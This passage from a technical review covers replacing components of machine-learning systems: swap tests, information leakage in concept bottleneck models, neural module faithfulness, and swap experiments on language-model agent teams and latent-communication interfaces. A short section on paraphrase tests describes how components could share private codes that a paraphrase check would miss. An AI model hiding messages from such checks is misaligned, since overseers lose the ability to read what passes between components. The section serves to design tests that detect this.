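With all three methods, the networks scored 86.3% on their original tasks, with no loss in performance. When both networks trained on the same task, CIFAR-10, several combinations of methods eliminated the gap.

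The shared head acts as an interface specification that developers can run. Gygli and colleagues trained one network with the head, froze the head, and later trained a second network with it. Accuracy after the exchange was 72.7%, 4 points lower than when both networks were trained together. A supplier with the frozen head could therefore build a compatible component without access to the other one, though for this result the networks also had the same initial weights.

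To test replacement in practice, they also trained three extractors of different architectures with one shared head to recognize five classes. They then retrained only the head, attached to one of the extractors, to recognize ten. When they connected the retrained head to the other two extractors without adjusting them, accuracy was 91.7% and 91.6%, compared with 94.6% and 93.3% for networks trained individually on all ten classes.

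Networks are harder to make compatible once they have different pretrained weights. When the two networks started from different pretrained weights instead of different random ones, accuracy after the exchange was 19.7% instead of 50.1% with the rotation head, and 52.3% instead of 65.8% with the head for common classes. Starting both from the same pretrained weights gave 74.3% without a shared head. Developers who want to exchange parts of a network without adapters therefore do best to agree on the starting weights and the shared head before training.

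## Interface probing: what information passes between components

Swap tests and stitching both score the whole system, and that score can stay high even when the signal between two components carries information the contract leaves out. Suppose one component is supposed to report whether a bird has a striped belly, but its confidence score also reveals the species. If every training run produces the same side effect, the swap gap is zero, and the problem goes unnoticed until someone installs a component that reports only stripes. To find it earlier, researchers have to examine the signal itself and check that it conveys what the contract specifies and nothing else.

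### Reading a signal with a probe

A *probe* is a simple model trained to predict a chosen property from the signal that crosses an interface. Researchers freeze the system, run it on many inputs, and record each signal with the property's true value. They train the probe on some of these records and test it on the rest. They then compare its accuracy with a baseline that uses only the information the signal is supposed to carry. For example, suppose one component should tell another only whether an animal has stripes, and researchers probe the signal for the animal's species. Stripes alone give some evidence of the species, so the baseline predicts species from the true answer about stripes. If the probe is correct 60% of the time and the baseline 15%, the signal carries extra information.

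A successful probe shows that the information is present, but a failed probe is weaker evidence that it is absent, since a more powerful probe might have found it. A successful probe also doesn't show that the receiving component uses the information. For example, a component that rounds every score to 0 or 1 before doing anything else discards any further information in the decimals. To find out whether a component depends on the extra information, researchers have to change the signal and measure what happens to the final score.

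### Concept bottleneck models

The best-studied interface of this kind is in the *concept bottleneck model*. A *concept predictor* takes an input, such as a photo, and outputs a number for each of a list of named concepts. A *label predictor* then predicts the label from those numbers alone. In the most common benchmark, the concepts are 112 attributes of birds, such as bill shape, and the label is one of 200 species. *Hard* models pass on each concept as 0 or 1, *soft* models pass on a probability, and *logit* models pass on the unbounded score used to calculate that probability.

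Concept bottleneck models have an unusually explicit contract between components, and developers can check it against true concept values. The same design now appears in software built on language models. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring What Matters* that a system is a concept bottleneck model if a language model answers fixed questions about an input and a rule turns the answers into a decision, such as whether an agent may take its next action.

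Under independent training, the label predictor learns from the true concepts, and under sequential training it learns from the outputs of a finished concept predictor. Joint training minimizes

λ · (concept loss) + (label loss)

where λ is the weight given to getting the concepts right. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, observe that this objective rewards each number for predicting its concept but never penalizes it for carrying anything else. In the worst case, a concept's representation could encode the entire input and still satisfy the concept loss.

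### Accurate labels from useless concepts

Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models*, built datasets in which the concepts could not help predict the label. In one, each point in a plane had a concept and a label that were independent of each other. In another, no point had any concept, so the correct concept prediction was always zero. They trained a small network to predict the concepts, then predicted each label from the three training points with the most similar concept scores. The table gives the percentage of labels predicted correctly, where guessing would get about 50%. For the last column, they ran the concept predictor many times with dropout on, rounded each prediction, and averaged the results.

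| Dataset | Soft concepts | Rounded concepts | Rounded, then averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept unrelated to label | 85.6 | 49.5 | 49.7 |
| No concept ever present | 98.1 | 47.4 | 48.7 |
| Odd or even digit, no relevant concept present | 67.3 | 50.5 | 50.2 |
| Label depends on how uncertain the concept is | 99.7 | 51.9 | 95.2 |

The experiment in the third row repeats an earlier one by Mahinpei and colleagues, who trained a model to classify handwritten digits as odd or even. Its only concepts were "this is a 3" and "this is a 4", and they removed every 3 and 4 from the data. The model still reached about 69% accuracy.

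Lockhart and colleagues explain the results geometrically. In the first dataset, the points form four clusters, centred at heights −2, −1, 1 and 2. The concept is present in the upper two, so the concept predictor in effect learns a horizontal line at height zero, and its confidence grows with distance from that line. From bottom to top, the clusters are labelled 0, 1, 0 and 1, so the predictor's exact score is enough to identify a point's cluster and therefore its label.

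The concept predictor here leaked information without receiving any signal about the labels, so leakage does not require joint training. Leakage can also be consistent across training runs. Every run on this data would probably learn much the same boundary, so a label predictor from one run would work with a concept predictor from another, and a swap test between seeds would miss the leakage.

### Measuring leakage in bits

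*Leakage* is information that crosses an interface beyond what the contract says the signal means. Researchers usually measure it with *mutual information*, written I(A;B), which is the number of bits by which knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. Let C be a true concept, Ĉ the signal that is supposed to represent it, and Y the label. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, gives these definitions:

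- *Task leakage*: I(Ĉ;Y) > I(C;Y). The signal says more about the label than the concept does.
- *Inter-concept leakage*: I(Ĉ_i;C_j) > I(C_i;C_j). The signal for one concept says more about another concept than the first concept itself does. For instance, the score for "striped belly" might reveal the colour of the wings.

In this invented example of task leakage, C and Y are independent fair coin flips, and the concept predictor gives these outputs.

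| C | Y | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.1 |

The output always matches the concept when rounded to 0 or 1, but its unrounded value completely determines the label. The concept C is independent of the label Y, so I(C;Y) is 0 bits, while I(Ĉ;Y) for the unrounded output Ĉ is 1 bit. The leak is the difference, 1 bit, and a label predictor trained on the unrounded outputs can be right every time.

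Replacing the concept predictor with one that outputs 0.85 when C is 1 and 0.15 when C is 0 lowers the label predictor's accuracy to 50%, and no other label predictor could do better with this signal. Yet the substitute's rounded answers are also always right, and its cross-entropy, the usual training loss for concepts, is slightly lower than the original's (0.1625 against 0.1643).

Joint training would strongly favour the leaky predictor. The leak raises concept loss by 0.0017 and lowers label loss by 0.693, so λ, the weight on concept loss, would have to be about 400 before the substitute without the leak had the lower joint loss. In the experiments in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025), values of λ above about 10 already tended to impair learning of the label or increase leakage.

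#### Problems with the measurements

The difference I(Ĉ;Y) − I(C;Y) can hide a leak when the signal has also lost some of what it should carry. Suppose the label has four values, one for each combination of two fair coin flips, C and D, and the component that should report C reports D instead. Both C and D give one bit about the label, so the difference is zero, although the signal contains a bit that C does not. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, avoid this by asking what the signal adds for someone who already has the true concepts:

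I(Y;Ĉ | C) = H(Y | C) − H(Y | Ĉ, C)

H(Y | C) is the uncertainty about the label that remains once C is known. In the example with D, the first term is 1 bit and the second is 0, so the leak is 1 bit.

To estimate the two terms, Makonnen and colleagues trained one classifier on the true concepts and another on the true concepts plus the signal, then compared their errors. They tested this on synthetic data with 30 controlled levels of leakage. The estimates mostly fell as leakage fell, but how steadily depended on the type of classifier. XGBoost, which uses decision trees, was the most reliable. True mutual information is never negative, but some estimates were, because both terms contain errors.

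An older measure of inter-concept leakage, the Oracle Impurity Score, uses probes. For each ordered pair of concepts, a small network is trained to predict the second concept from the representation of the first. Parisini and colleagues found that hard models, which can't leak by their definition, had scores comparable to those of models that leaked substantially. Repeated measurements of one model also varied widely, because each repetition trained new probes. Any probe result therefore needs several repetitions and a control on a system without leakage.

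### Which models leak most

Parisini and colleagues estimated both types of leakage on three synthetic datasets and two real ones, the bird photos and images of skin lesions. Hard models, whose parts were trained independently and whose concepts were rounded to 0 or 1, had leakage scores close to zero. Jointly trained soft models leaked, and logit models generally leaked more, because an unbounded number can carry more information than a yes-or-no concept needs. In both soft and logit models, leakage was highest when λ was low. Raising λ reduced leakage but did not eliminate it, and the minimum was higher for logit models.

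Leakage also increased when the concepts were not enough to determine the label. When Parisini and colleagues removed a substantial share of the concepts, leakage rose in 14 of the 15 types of model they compared. Using a label predictor too simple for the true relationship between concepts and labels raised leakage in 7 of 9. In both cases, the system can improve its score by passing on information that the contract doesn't cover.

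The evidence on sequential training is more mixed. Ragkousis and Parbhoo (2024), in *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models*, consider joint models more prone to leakage because joint training, unlike sequential training, lets the label predictor shape the concept probabilities. But the results on useless concepts show that a sequential label predictor can still exploit information already present in those probabilities.

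Researchers disagree about leakage even in hard models, which round their concept predictions. Lockhart and colleagues say rounding prevents leakage completely, while Makonnen and colleagues cite work that found a weaker form of it in hard models. The disagreement may stem from how the label predictor is trained. Errors in the rounded concepts can correlate with the label. A label predictor trained on those concepts can learn to use the correlation, but one trained on true concepts can't, because its training data doesn't contain the errors.

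Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, compared models whose concept labels came from human experts with models whose labels came from vision-language models. Most of the models were trained sequentially, and all passed on logits. To measure leakage, they sorted the concepts by how strongly each correlates with the label, weakest first. They trained one simple classifier on the true values of the first few concepts and another on the predicted values, and recorded the second classifier's advantage. They repeated this with progressively more concepts and averaged the advantages, scaled so that the maximum is 1. Each cell below gives the F1 score for the label (maximum 1), then the leakage.

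| Source of concept labels | Find a red pill shape | Gender of a celebrity | Bird species |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 0.99 / 0.18 | 0.95 / 0.41 | 0.69 / 0.10 |
| LLaVA, answering questions | 0.54 / 0.14 | 0.95 / 0.99 | 0.66 / 0.02 |
| CLIP, similarity of image and text | 0.96 / 0.64 | 0.99 / 0.53 | 0.68 / 0.01 |
| Grounding DINO, object detection | 0.52 / 0.06 | 0.98 / 0.92 | 0.60 / 0.02 |

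On celebrity photos, all four models predicted the label about equally well, but their leakage ranged from 0.41 to 0.99. Low leakage is not always a good sign, since two models with little leakage on the red pill task had also learned almost nothing about the label.

The CLIP model did well on that task even though its concept predictions were very poor. Their average ranking score (the area under the ROC curve) was 0.31, against 0.99 for the model with expert labels. Random scores would get 0.5, so a figure this low suggests either that the concepts were systematically reversed or that the average was computed in an unusual way.

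### Changing the signal

#### Substituting the true value

The most direct test of whether the label predictor depends on leakage is to replace each predicted concept with its true value. This is a swap test with a perfect concept predictor, so a label predictor that relies only on the concepts should do at least as well as before. Parisini and colleagues compared pairs of models that looked almost identical by ordinary measures. The last column shows how many percentage points less accurate the label predictor is with true concepts than one trained directly on them.

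| Dataset | Model | Concept accuracy (%) | Label accuracy (%) | Lost with true concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabularToy | Soft, λ = 5 | 99.3 | 99.0 | 0.0 |
| TabularToy | Logit, λ = 5 | 99.5 | 99.1 | 30.1 |
| dSprites | Logit, λ = 5 | 99.3 | 96.5 | 0.0 |
| dSprites | Logit, λ = 0.5 | 99.2 | 96.5 | 13.9 |
| 3dshapes | Soft, λ = 0.1 | 100 | 100 | 0.0 |
| 3dshapes | Soft, λ = 0.01 | 100 | 100 | 67.4 |

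The last model predicted every concept and every label correctly, but its label predictor was only about 33% accurate when given perfect concepts as input. Across eight dataset variants, the correlation between this drop in accuracy and Parisini and colleagues' measure of task leakage ranged from 0.49 to 0.84.

They argue that a loss in this test always means leakage has occurred, while the absence of a loss doesn't rule it out. The first claim seems slightly too strong, because a label predictor that never received an input of exactly 1 during training could fail on it for that reason alone. In a logit model, "certainly present" would correspond to infinity, so researchers usually substitute the 5th and 95th percentiles of the observed scores, as Almudévar and colleagues explain. The choice of these values can affect the result. One control would be to substitute the old predictor's average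 score for each concept value, which keeps the inputs within the range the label predictor received in training.

The "true" values may also be wrong. Skirzyński and colleagues reviewed the ten most used datasets for these models and found that the bird dataset has noisy, missing and subjective annotations.

#### Rounding

Rounding the signal tests whether the score depends on the decimals, and it doesn't require true values. If researchers round the signal and leave the label predictor unchanged, they learn whether that predictor depends on the decimals. If they also train a new label predictor on the rounded signal, as in the experiments with useless concepts, they learn whether rounding removed the useful information.

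The score can drop after rounding even without leakage, because a probability can carry legitimate uncertainty that rounding removes. Skirzyński and colleagues give the example of checking a completed Sudoku board, which is valid only if all 27 rows, columns and blocks are valid. If the predictor is wrong about each of these 1% of the time, independently, a rule applied to the rounded answers will reject 1 − 0.99²⁷, or about 24%, of valid boards. A rule applied to the probabilities could at least identify the doubtful boards.

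In one of Lockhart and colleagues' experiments, uncertainty about the concept helped predict the label, and rounding the signal lowered accuracy from 99.7% to 51.9%. Their averaging method reached 95.2%, and its accuracy was still at chance where the concepts were useless. It is therefore a better test than plain rounding when the interface contract allows the signal to express uncertainty, although it reached only 59.5% on a similar dataset.

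Ragkousis and Parbhoo use the difference between rounded and unrounded concepts to locate a leak. They first train a decision tree on the true yes-or-no concepts to sort the examples into groups. Within each group, they check whether splitting further on the unrounded scores for the same concepts helps predict the label. The reduction in uncertainty from a split estimates the leak in that group, and the concept used for the split is the one responsible. A developer could then write a tighter contract for those cases only.

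#### Paraphrasing

When components exchange text, another language model can paraphrase their messages. If the contract gives words their ordinary meanings, a paraphrase should work as well as the original. But if the sender and receiver have attached a private meaning to a choice of synonym, the order of a list or the length of a sentence, paraphrasing may destroy it.

A test that paraphrases the messages between components needs a control for paraphrasing mistakes, such as a pair that was trained separately. If paraphrasing lowers the jointly trained pair's score from 80 to 71 and the separately trained pair's from 79 to 77, two of the nine points lost are probably due to missing detail and about seven to dependence on the exact wording. The researcher should also check that the paraphrase leaves names, numbers and instructions unchanged, since a contract may require these word for word.

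Passing the paraphrase test is weak evidence that messages carry no private code, because a paraphrase can preserve one. For example, if mentioning a second document always means "ignore the first one", a careful paraphrase will still mention the second document. A more thorough test extracts only the content the contract allows, such as a list of facts, and has a model write a new message from it.

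### Modules that do each other's work

A system can give the right answer even when its components divide the work differently from what their names suggest. *Neural module networks* assemble a program for each question from small learned modules, each with its own task. To check the sentence "All the dogs are black", the program finds the dogs, selects the black ones, counts both sets and compares the counts. The modules usually learn together, from the final answer alone.

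In *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020) tested whether each module performs its intended function, a property they call *module-wise faithfulness*. Human annotators specified what every module should output for 536 examples about pairs of images and 215 examples about passages of text. The evaluation used correct programs so that errors in assembling a program would not lower the modules' scores.

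For images, a module gives each candidate box a probability that it belongs in the output. The test counts a box as selected if its probability exceeds 0.5, and as correct if it overlaps enough with a box that an annotator drew. *Precision* is the share of selected boxes that are correct, *recall* is the share of annotated boxes that the module found, and the score is their harmonic mean, F1. For example, if a module selects four boxes, three of them correct, and finds three of the six annotated dogs, its precision is 0.75, its recall is 0.5 and its F1 is 0.6.

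For text, a module spreads probability over the words of the passage. Its score is

−Σ_i log(probability on the words of correct span i)

where lower is better. A module that puts half its probability on the only correct span scores 0.69.

Subramanian and colleagues found that modules trained only on final answers did not do their intended jobs, even when their programs were correct. In one example, the network correctly rejected a statement about black dogs, but the module that should have found all the dogs missed one because it had taken over part of the filtering. Replacing that module with an accurate dog finder would change a division of labour that the rest of the network may depend on.

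Three changes made the modules more faithful, at little cost to accuracy.

- *A weaker counting module.* The original one could see the image features, so it could do some of the finding and filtering itself. An alternative with no parameters just added up the probabilities, which forces the earlier modules to get them right. But it counts 20 boxes at 5% each as one object, and it can count overlapping boxes twice. A compromise with fewer than 300 parameters learns to ignore overlapping and doubtful boxes, without seeing the image features.
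- *Direct training of individual modules.* They trained the finding and filtering modules in advance on another image dataset for which correct boxes were available. For text, they used simple rules to generate the numbers and dates that the modules should output.
- *Word representations without context.* Language models normally mix information from the whole sentence into each word's representation. A module that receives "dogs" could therefore also pick up "black". Giving it a representation of the word alone limits it to its own part of the question.

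They also warn against leaving gaps in the set of modules. If no module picks out the longest of several touchdowns, the module that should find all touchdowns has to return only the longest. A module that can answer directly from the text is also a problem, because the other modules get no training whenever the program uses it.

### Whether leakage is a defect

Most researchers on concept bottleneck models treat leakage as a fault to eliminate, but Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some of it is necessary because real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete. For example, if "scales" isn't on the list, a model limited to the listed concepts can't reliably recognize reptiles. Leakage is *benign* if the signal carries the information about the label that the concepts miss, and if the part of the signal that represents each concept is separate from the rest, so that a person can correct the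 concept without destroying the extra information.

Espinosa Zarlenga trained a model on the bird photos with 22 of the 112 concepts, plus 500 extra numbers with no assigned meaning. The training loss included an additional term, the label loss when every concept is replaced by its true value. The model identified 73.31% of species, against 47.61% for an independently trained model with no extra numbers. Its concepts were about as accurate as the independent model's, and correcting them improved its answers. Its label predictor also relied on much the same concepts. On average, 4.31 of its five most heavily weighted inputs for a species were also among the independent model's top five. The overlap was 4.45 between two independent models with different seeds, and only 2.01 for a version trained without the additional loss term.

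Without that loss term, several leaky models almost completely stopped responding to corrections when the concepts were incomplete. Espinosa Zarlenga also accepts that leakage can do serious damage when the data changes after training, and does not try to rebut concerns about shortcuts. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) takes a middle position, arguing that task leakage can be useful if developers control it well, but that leakage between concepts is always undesirable.

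The case for benign leakage doesn't show that the concept predictor can be replaced. When a person corrects a concept, the 500 extra numbers still come from the original concept predictor, but replacing that predictor changes them too. Training a new predictor on the same 22 concepts would not make it arrange its extra numbers in the same way, so the label predictor would receive noise in place of useful information. A model can therefore pass the test with true concepts and fail a swap test. Nobody in this debate seems to have run both tests on the same models.

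Leakage threatens replaceability when the receiving component uses the leaked information, the contract doesn't mention it, and an acceptable substitute might not reproduce it. If the receiver ignores the information, replacing the sender does no harm. Replacement also works if every available substitute leaks in the same way, as predictors trained on Lockhart and colleagues' four clusters probably would, but only until someone supplies a component that doesn't leak.

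Developers can also remove the conflict by putting the useful extra information into the contract, either as additional named concepts or as a fixed format for the unnamed numbers. Almudévar and colleagues instead use training to remove the leak. They fix a target for each concept in advance, 3 if it is present and −3 if it is absent, penalize any deviation from it, and add random noise to the signal. Small differences between scores, such as 0.8 and 0.9 in the example above, would then be hard to use. Separate teams could build to the same targets, but their labels would be less accurate if the concepts are incomplete.

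## Swap tests on language-model agents, their message channels and their software

Language-model agents mostly communicate in ordinary text, so models from different developers share a vocabulary before anyone trains them to work together. That should make them easier to swap than the halves of image classifiers. But text also carries formatting, phrasing and working habits that no contract specifies, and a partner may come to rely on them. Several recent experiments swapped parts that had never trained together. A large performance drop in such an experiment still shows that one part depends on another, but joint training can't have caused that dependence.

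### Replacing one member of a trained team

Xie, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TeamTR*, trained teams of language models that solve problems by taking turns reading a shared transcript and adding a message to it. All the agents learn from one reward for the team's result. In each stage of training, the agents update one at a time while the others stay frozen. A single update is therefore sequential training, but over many stages each agent repeatedly adapts to the others, which can create the same dependence as joint training.

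Changing one agent changes what the others read. For example, the first agent might start writing its plans as equations when the second has only been trained on paragraphs. If the developers save computing time by collecting transcripts once, at the start of the stage, the second agent trains on transcripts that are one update out of date and the third on transcripts two updates out of date.

To keep these shifts small, Xie and colleagues limit how far an agent may move in one update. They take M messages that the old version of the agent wrote and compare the probabilities that the old and new versions give to each token x_u (a word or part of a word):

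D = (1/M) Σ_m Σ_u log [ p_old(x_u) / p_new(x_u) ]

D is an estimate of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two versions behave identically. It must stay below a limit δ, which they set at 0.01. Let f be any bounded quantity measured on the transcripts, such as the share that contain equations. By the time the i-th agent updates, the average of f has moved by at most

(√2 · γ / (1 − γ)) · max|f| · Σ_{k<i} √δ_k

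where γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later turns count. The sum has one term for each earlier update. If all the limits are equal, a team of n agents that trains on old transcripts accumulates 0 + 1 + … + (n − 1) = n(n − 1)/2 such terms, or 3 for a team of three and 28 for a team of eight. Collecting new transcripts after every update removes them.

On a set of 500 mathematics problems, teams of 1.7-billion-parameter models trained on old transcripts had 82.1% accuracy with two agents and 58.7% with eight. Teams trained on new transcripts had 83.5% accuracy with two agents and 87.9% with eight.

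#### The swap

Xie and colleagues trained a team of three Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters for 20 stages, then replaced the smallest with Qwen3-8B, a newer and much larger model. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, immediately fell by about 18 points, then recovered gradually as training continued.

A drop like this could come from co-adaptation or from a mismatch in format. Xie and colleagues partly separated the two by removing format differences one at a time. Some Qwen2.5 installations insert a default system prompt (standing instructions at the start of the context) that Qwen3 installations may lack. Qwen3 can also put its reasoning inside special tags, and the team needed a common format for calls to software tools. Each row below keeps the changes from the rows above it, and the last column gives accuracy after another 20 stages of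 training.

| Change made to the newcomer or the team | Drop at the swap (points) | Later accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.3 | 58.2 |
| Same system prompt for all agents | 12.1 | 67.5 |
| Reasoning tags switched off | 8.7 | 73.1 |
| Tool calls converted to one layout | 6.2 | 76.8 |
| Newcomer trained to imitate the old agent | 2.9 | 85.3 |

About two thirds of the drop, 12.1 of the 18.3 points, disappeared when all the agents used the same format. A written contract could have specified all three conventions. The share each contributes may depend on the order in which the researchers fixed them.

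The last step, *alignment*, used 500 contexts from the old team's transcripts. The newcomer learned to reproduce what the old agent had written in them until D fell below the limit of 0.01. (This limit is extremely strict for one model imitating another if D is summed over a whole message, so the implementation may average over tokens.) Alignment reduced the drop by another 3.3 points. This could reflect co-adaptation, with the two remaining agents relying on the old agent's particular way of writing, but the newcomer may also have been unfamiliar with this kind of transcript. Repeating the swap in a team whose members had never trained together would help distinguish these explanations. The effect is also small, equal to one problem out of 30, and the table doesn't report the spread across runs.

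The result fits what Yu and colleagues found in Hanabi, where a new partner did better the more often it would have chosen the same moves as the old one. If only close imitations of the old agent are acceptable substitutes, very few agents can replace it. The later accuracy of 85.3% doesn't measure replaceability, because the whole team kept training after the swap.

The new model also has five times as many parameters, so it probably solves more problems by itself, which would hide some of the damage from the mismatch. The interaction contrast would account for this, but it requires a second team trained with Qwen3-8B from the start. Xie and colleagues' guarantee of improvement covers the training that follows a replacement but explicitly excludes the replacement step, and they do not claim that a swap is safe.

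### A go-between with frozen neighbours

Another way to limit dependence is to train only one component. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *C-3PO*, trained a small model that works between a retriever and a generator, while both of those stayed frozen. The go-between has three jobs:

- It decides whether a question needs a search and, if so, writes the query.
- It chooses which of the retrieved documents to pass on.
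- For harder questions, it decides whether to search again or let the generator answer.

One model does all three jobs and learns them together by reinforcement learning. The reward is 1 if the generator's final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. To credit each decision, Chen and colleagues try several options at each step and continue each one to a final answer. A decision's score is the fraction of its final answers that are correct, so a search that leads to three correct answers and one wrong answer scores 0.75.

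During training, the generator was Qwen2-72B and the retriever searched a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. With a 1.5-billion-parameter go-between, the system answered an average of 63.5% of questions correctly across six datasets, compared with 51.4% for ordinary retrieval. Without retraining, Chen and colleagues then replaced the retriever with Google search, tried three other generators, and ran the tests on two new datasets. The table gives the percentage of correct answers and the lead over the best competing method with the same generator.

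| Generator | FreshQA | Lead | MultiHop-RAG | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-72B (used in training) | 72.8 | 5.6 | 50.0 | 3.7 |
| Qwen2-7B | 61.0 | 3.2 | 41.6 | 2.4 |
| Llama3.3-70B | 71.6 | 4.2 | 47.2 | 3.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 74.6 | 2.6 | 55.4 | 1.7 |

The go-between helped every generator, which is good evidence that it can be reused. But on both datasets its lead was largest with Qwen2-72B, the generator it was trained with, so it may have adapted somewhat to that model. Chen and colleagues want the go-between to learn what the generator already knows, which differs from one generator to another. Alternatively, the other generators may have had less to gain. Testing this would require training a second go-between with another generator, such as Llama, and scoring all four combinations of go-between and generator. The effect of changing the retriever is also unknown, because there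 are no scores on these two datasets with the original one.

The decision about when to skip a search is probably the part most specific to the generator, but the system doesn't need it for accuracy. When Chen and colleagues forced the go-between to plan and search for every question, Qwen2-72B scored 74.8 on FreshQA and 50.4 on MultiHop-RAG, slightly higher than when the go-between could skip searches. Searching every time does require more computation.

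Freezing both neighbours probably explains much of the success. A private code earns reward only if the receiver learns to decode it, and a frozen generator can't learn. The go-between has to use words with the meanings Qwen2-72B learned in its earlier training, and other language models learned the same meanings for most of those words. In the TeamTR experiments every agent could change, so this protection was missing.

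### Messages made of hidden states

Writing out a message takes time, because the sender produces it token by token and the receiver then processes it. Some developers avoid this by passing hidden states directly from one model to another, which they call *latent communication*. A small learned interface converts the sender's states into input for the receiver.

In *LatBridge*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether such an interface still works when the sender changes. They took an interface trained with an existing method, Interlat, for one particular sender and receiver, and replaced only the sender. The models were very small, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters and Llama-3.2 with 1 billion. The tasks were solving 200 competition problems from the MATH dataset and choosing the next action in 134 simulated household tasks from ALFWorld. The receiver saw only a fixed instruction and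 the hidden-state message, not the problem itself. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over three seeds.

| Task | Receiver | Original sender | Replaced sender | No message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Qwen | 12.00 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| MATH | Llama | 5.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| ALFWorld | Qwen | 23.63 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| ALFWorld | Llama | 19.41 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Zhu and colleagues report the share of the benefit from communication that survives the swap:

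(replaced − no message) / (original − no message)

For the Qwen receiver on MATH, this ratio is 0.17 / 11.5, or about 1.5%. For the Llama receiver it is 10%, but that means one problem solved out of 200 instead of ten. On ALFWorld the ratio is zero.

The scores are low even with the original sender, as expected from such small models, but the collapse is much too large to be noise. The likely cause is that the two senders represent information in different coordinates. Their hidden states also differ in length (896 numbers per token for Qwen and 2,048 for Llama). A projection changed the new sender's states to the required length, but nobody retrained the interface to read them. The same was true of Gygli and colleagues' hybrid image classifiers, which also scored at chance. Only a trained adapter, such as a stitching layer, could show whether the new sender's states held the right information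 in another form.

#### Adapters that meet in the middle

The system that Zhu and colleagues propose uses such adapters, but avoids training one for every pair of models. A third language model, the Bridge, stays frozen in the middle. Every sender has an input interface that leads to the Bridge, and every receiver has an output interface that leads from it. Each interface is a fixed map plus a small trained correction:

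g(h) = W₀h + (α/r) · B · A · h

Here h is a hidden state, W₀ is the fixed map, α is a scaling constant, and A and B are trained matrices that pass the correction through only r = 32 dimensions. The standard interface has between 57,000 and 131,000 trained parameters for the small models. Five senders and five receivers would need 25 direct interfaces but only 10 through the Bridge. When the sender changes, the receiver's interface stays the same. The Bridge thus works as a contract that developers can run, much like Gygli and colleagues' frozen shared head. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that changing the Bridge may make all the interfaces unusable.

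With matching interfaces, eight combinations of the small models averaged 14.8% on MATH and 27.3% on ALFWorld, slightly higher than the original Interlat pairs scored. For models with seven and eight billion parameters, the averages were 28.7% and 28.0%.

These scores are weaker evidence about the sender than they appear to be. The Bridge receives a prompt describing the task as well as the sender's hidden states, so it could solve part of the task without the sender. Zhu and colleagues tested whether receivers use the message by replacing the Bridge's output for one problem with its output for another. For Qwen receivers, accuracy on MATH fell from 22.7% to 0.4%. But this test doesn't show how much of the Bridge's output depends on the sender. An ablation in two of the small configurations provides better evidence. Removing the trained input interface lowered accuracy from 11.0% to 2.5%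 on MATH and from 22.4% to zero on ALFWorld.

In a second, faster mode, the system doesn't use the sender's states. Instead, it passes the receiver's own embeddings for the words of the task prompt through an output interface, so accuracy is the same whichever sender the system has. With a small Qwen Bridge and receiver, for example, accuracy on MATH is 16.5% for both senders. The sender therefore passes a swap test trivially, as a retriever would if the generator ignored its passages. With the larger models, receivers also did better in this mode than in the full one, which uses the sender's hidden states. This held in all 16 comparisons, with averages of 50.5% against 28.7% on MATH.

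Even in the full mode, the two best MATH scores with the larger models (39.0% and 38.5%) came from configurations that passed the Bridge's output to the receiver as re-embedded words instead of hidden states. A text interface would not have needed this kind of adapter.

### A new model with an old history

Swapping models in the middle of a task raises another problem, because the new model receives a record of what the old one did. *New Model, Old Habits* (Choi, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) studied this with off-the-shelf models that had not trained together. The agents worked through sequences of jobs in which later jobs depended on earlier ones, such as buying compatible parts within one budget. After about 25%, 50% or 75% of a sequence, a second model took over with the full history, including the first model's reasoning, its actions and their results.

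The experiments covered shopping, travel planning and web search, with three pairs of models. Choi and colleagues scored each model by the share of the remaining jobs it completed. Writing S_X and S_Y for the scores of models X and Y when each uses its own history, and S_{X→Y} for the score of Y when it inherits X's history, they compared

S_{X→Y} − S_Y with S_X − S_Y

The two were strongly correlated (r = 0.93). A weak model usually did better with a strong model's history than with its own, and a strong model usually did worse with a weak model's history. For example, when Qwen3.5-4B took over a shopping sequence from Qwen3.5-27B, it gained about 35 points over its own baseline, compared with a gap of nearly 50 points between the two models.

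The correlation is probably somewhat inflated because both quantities subtract the same S_Y, so an error in measuring S_Y would push them in the same direction even if history had no effect. The direction of the changes is still informative, and it persisted (r = 0.91) when the researchers compared only runs where the two histories had the same pattern of successes and failures. The weak model's earlier mistakes therefore can't fully explain the changes, though histories with the same outcomes may still differ in other ways.

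Choi and colleagues looked for the rest of the explanation in the models' habits. They measured features such as the number of words in a search query or how often the model mentions the budget, and calculated

(v_{X→Y} − v_Y) / (v_X − v_Y)

where v is the average value of a feature. Suppose model Y normally writes 4-word queries, X writes 10-word queries, and Y writes 8-word queries after inheriting X's history. The result is 4/6, or 0.67, which means that Y has moved two thirds of the way towards X's habit. In the shopping task, Qwen3.5-27B usually mentions the budget and checks its work more often than Qwen3.5-4B. With the smaller model's history, it did so nearly as rarely as the smaller model. A language model's claims about which features matter could be arbitrary, and Choi and colleagues did use one to propose the features, but they measured them with fixed rules.

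They also edited the history before handing it over, either deleting the reasoning or having a model summarize each earlier job. The table gives the average score across the three environments after the swap.

| Swap | Full history | Reasoning deleted | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B → Qwen3.5-27B | 23.7 | 25.3 | 29.9 |
| Qwen3.5-4B → DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 38.6 | 38.2 | 43.8 |
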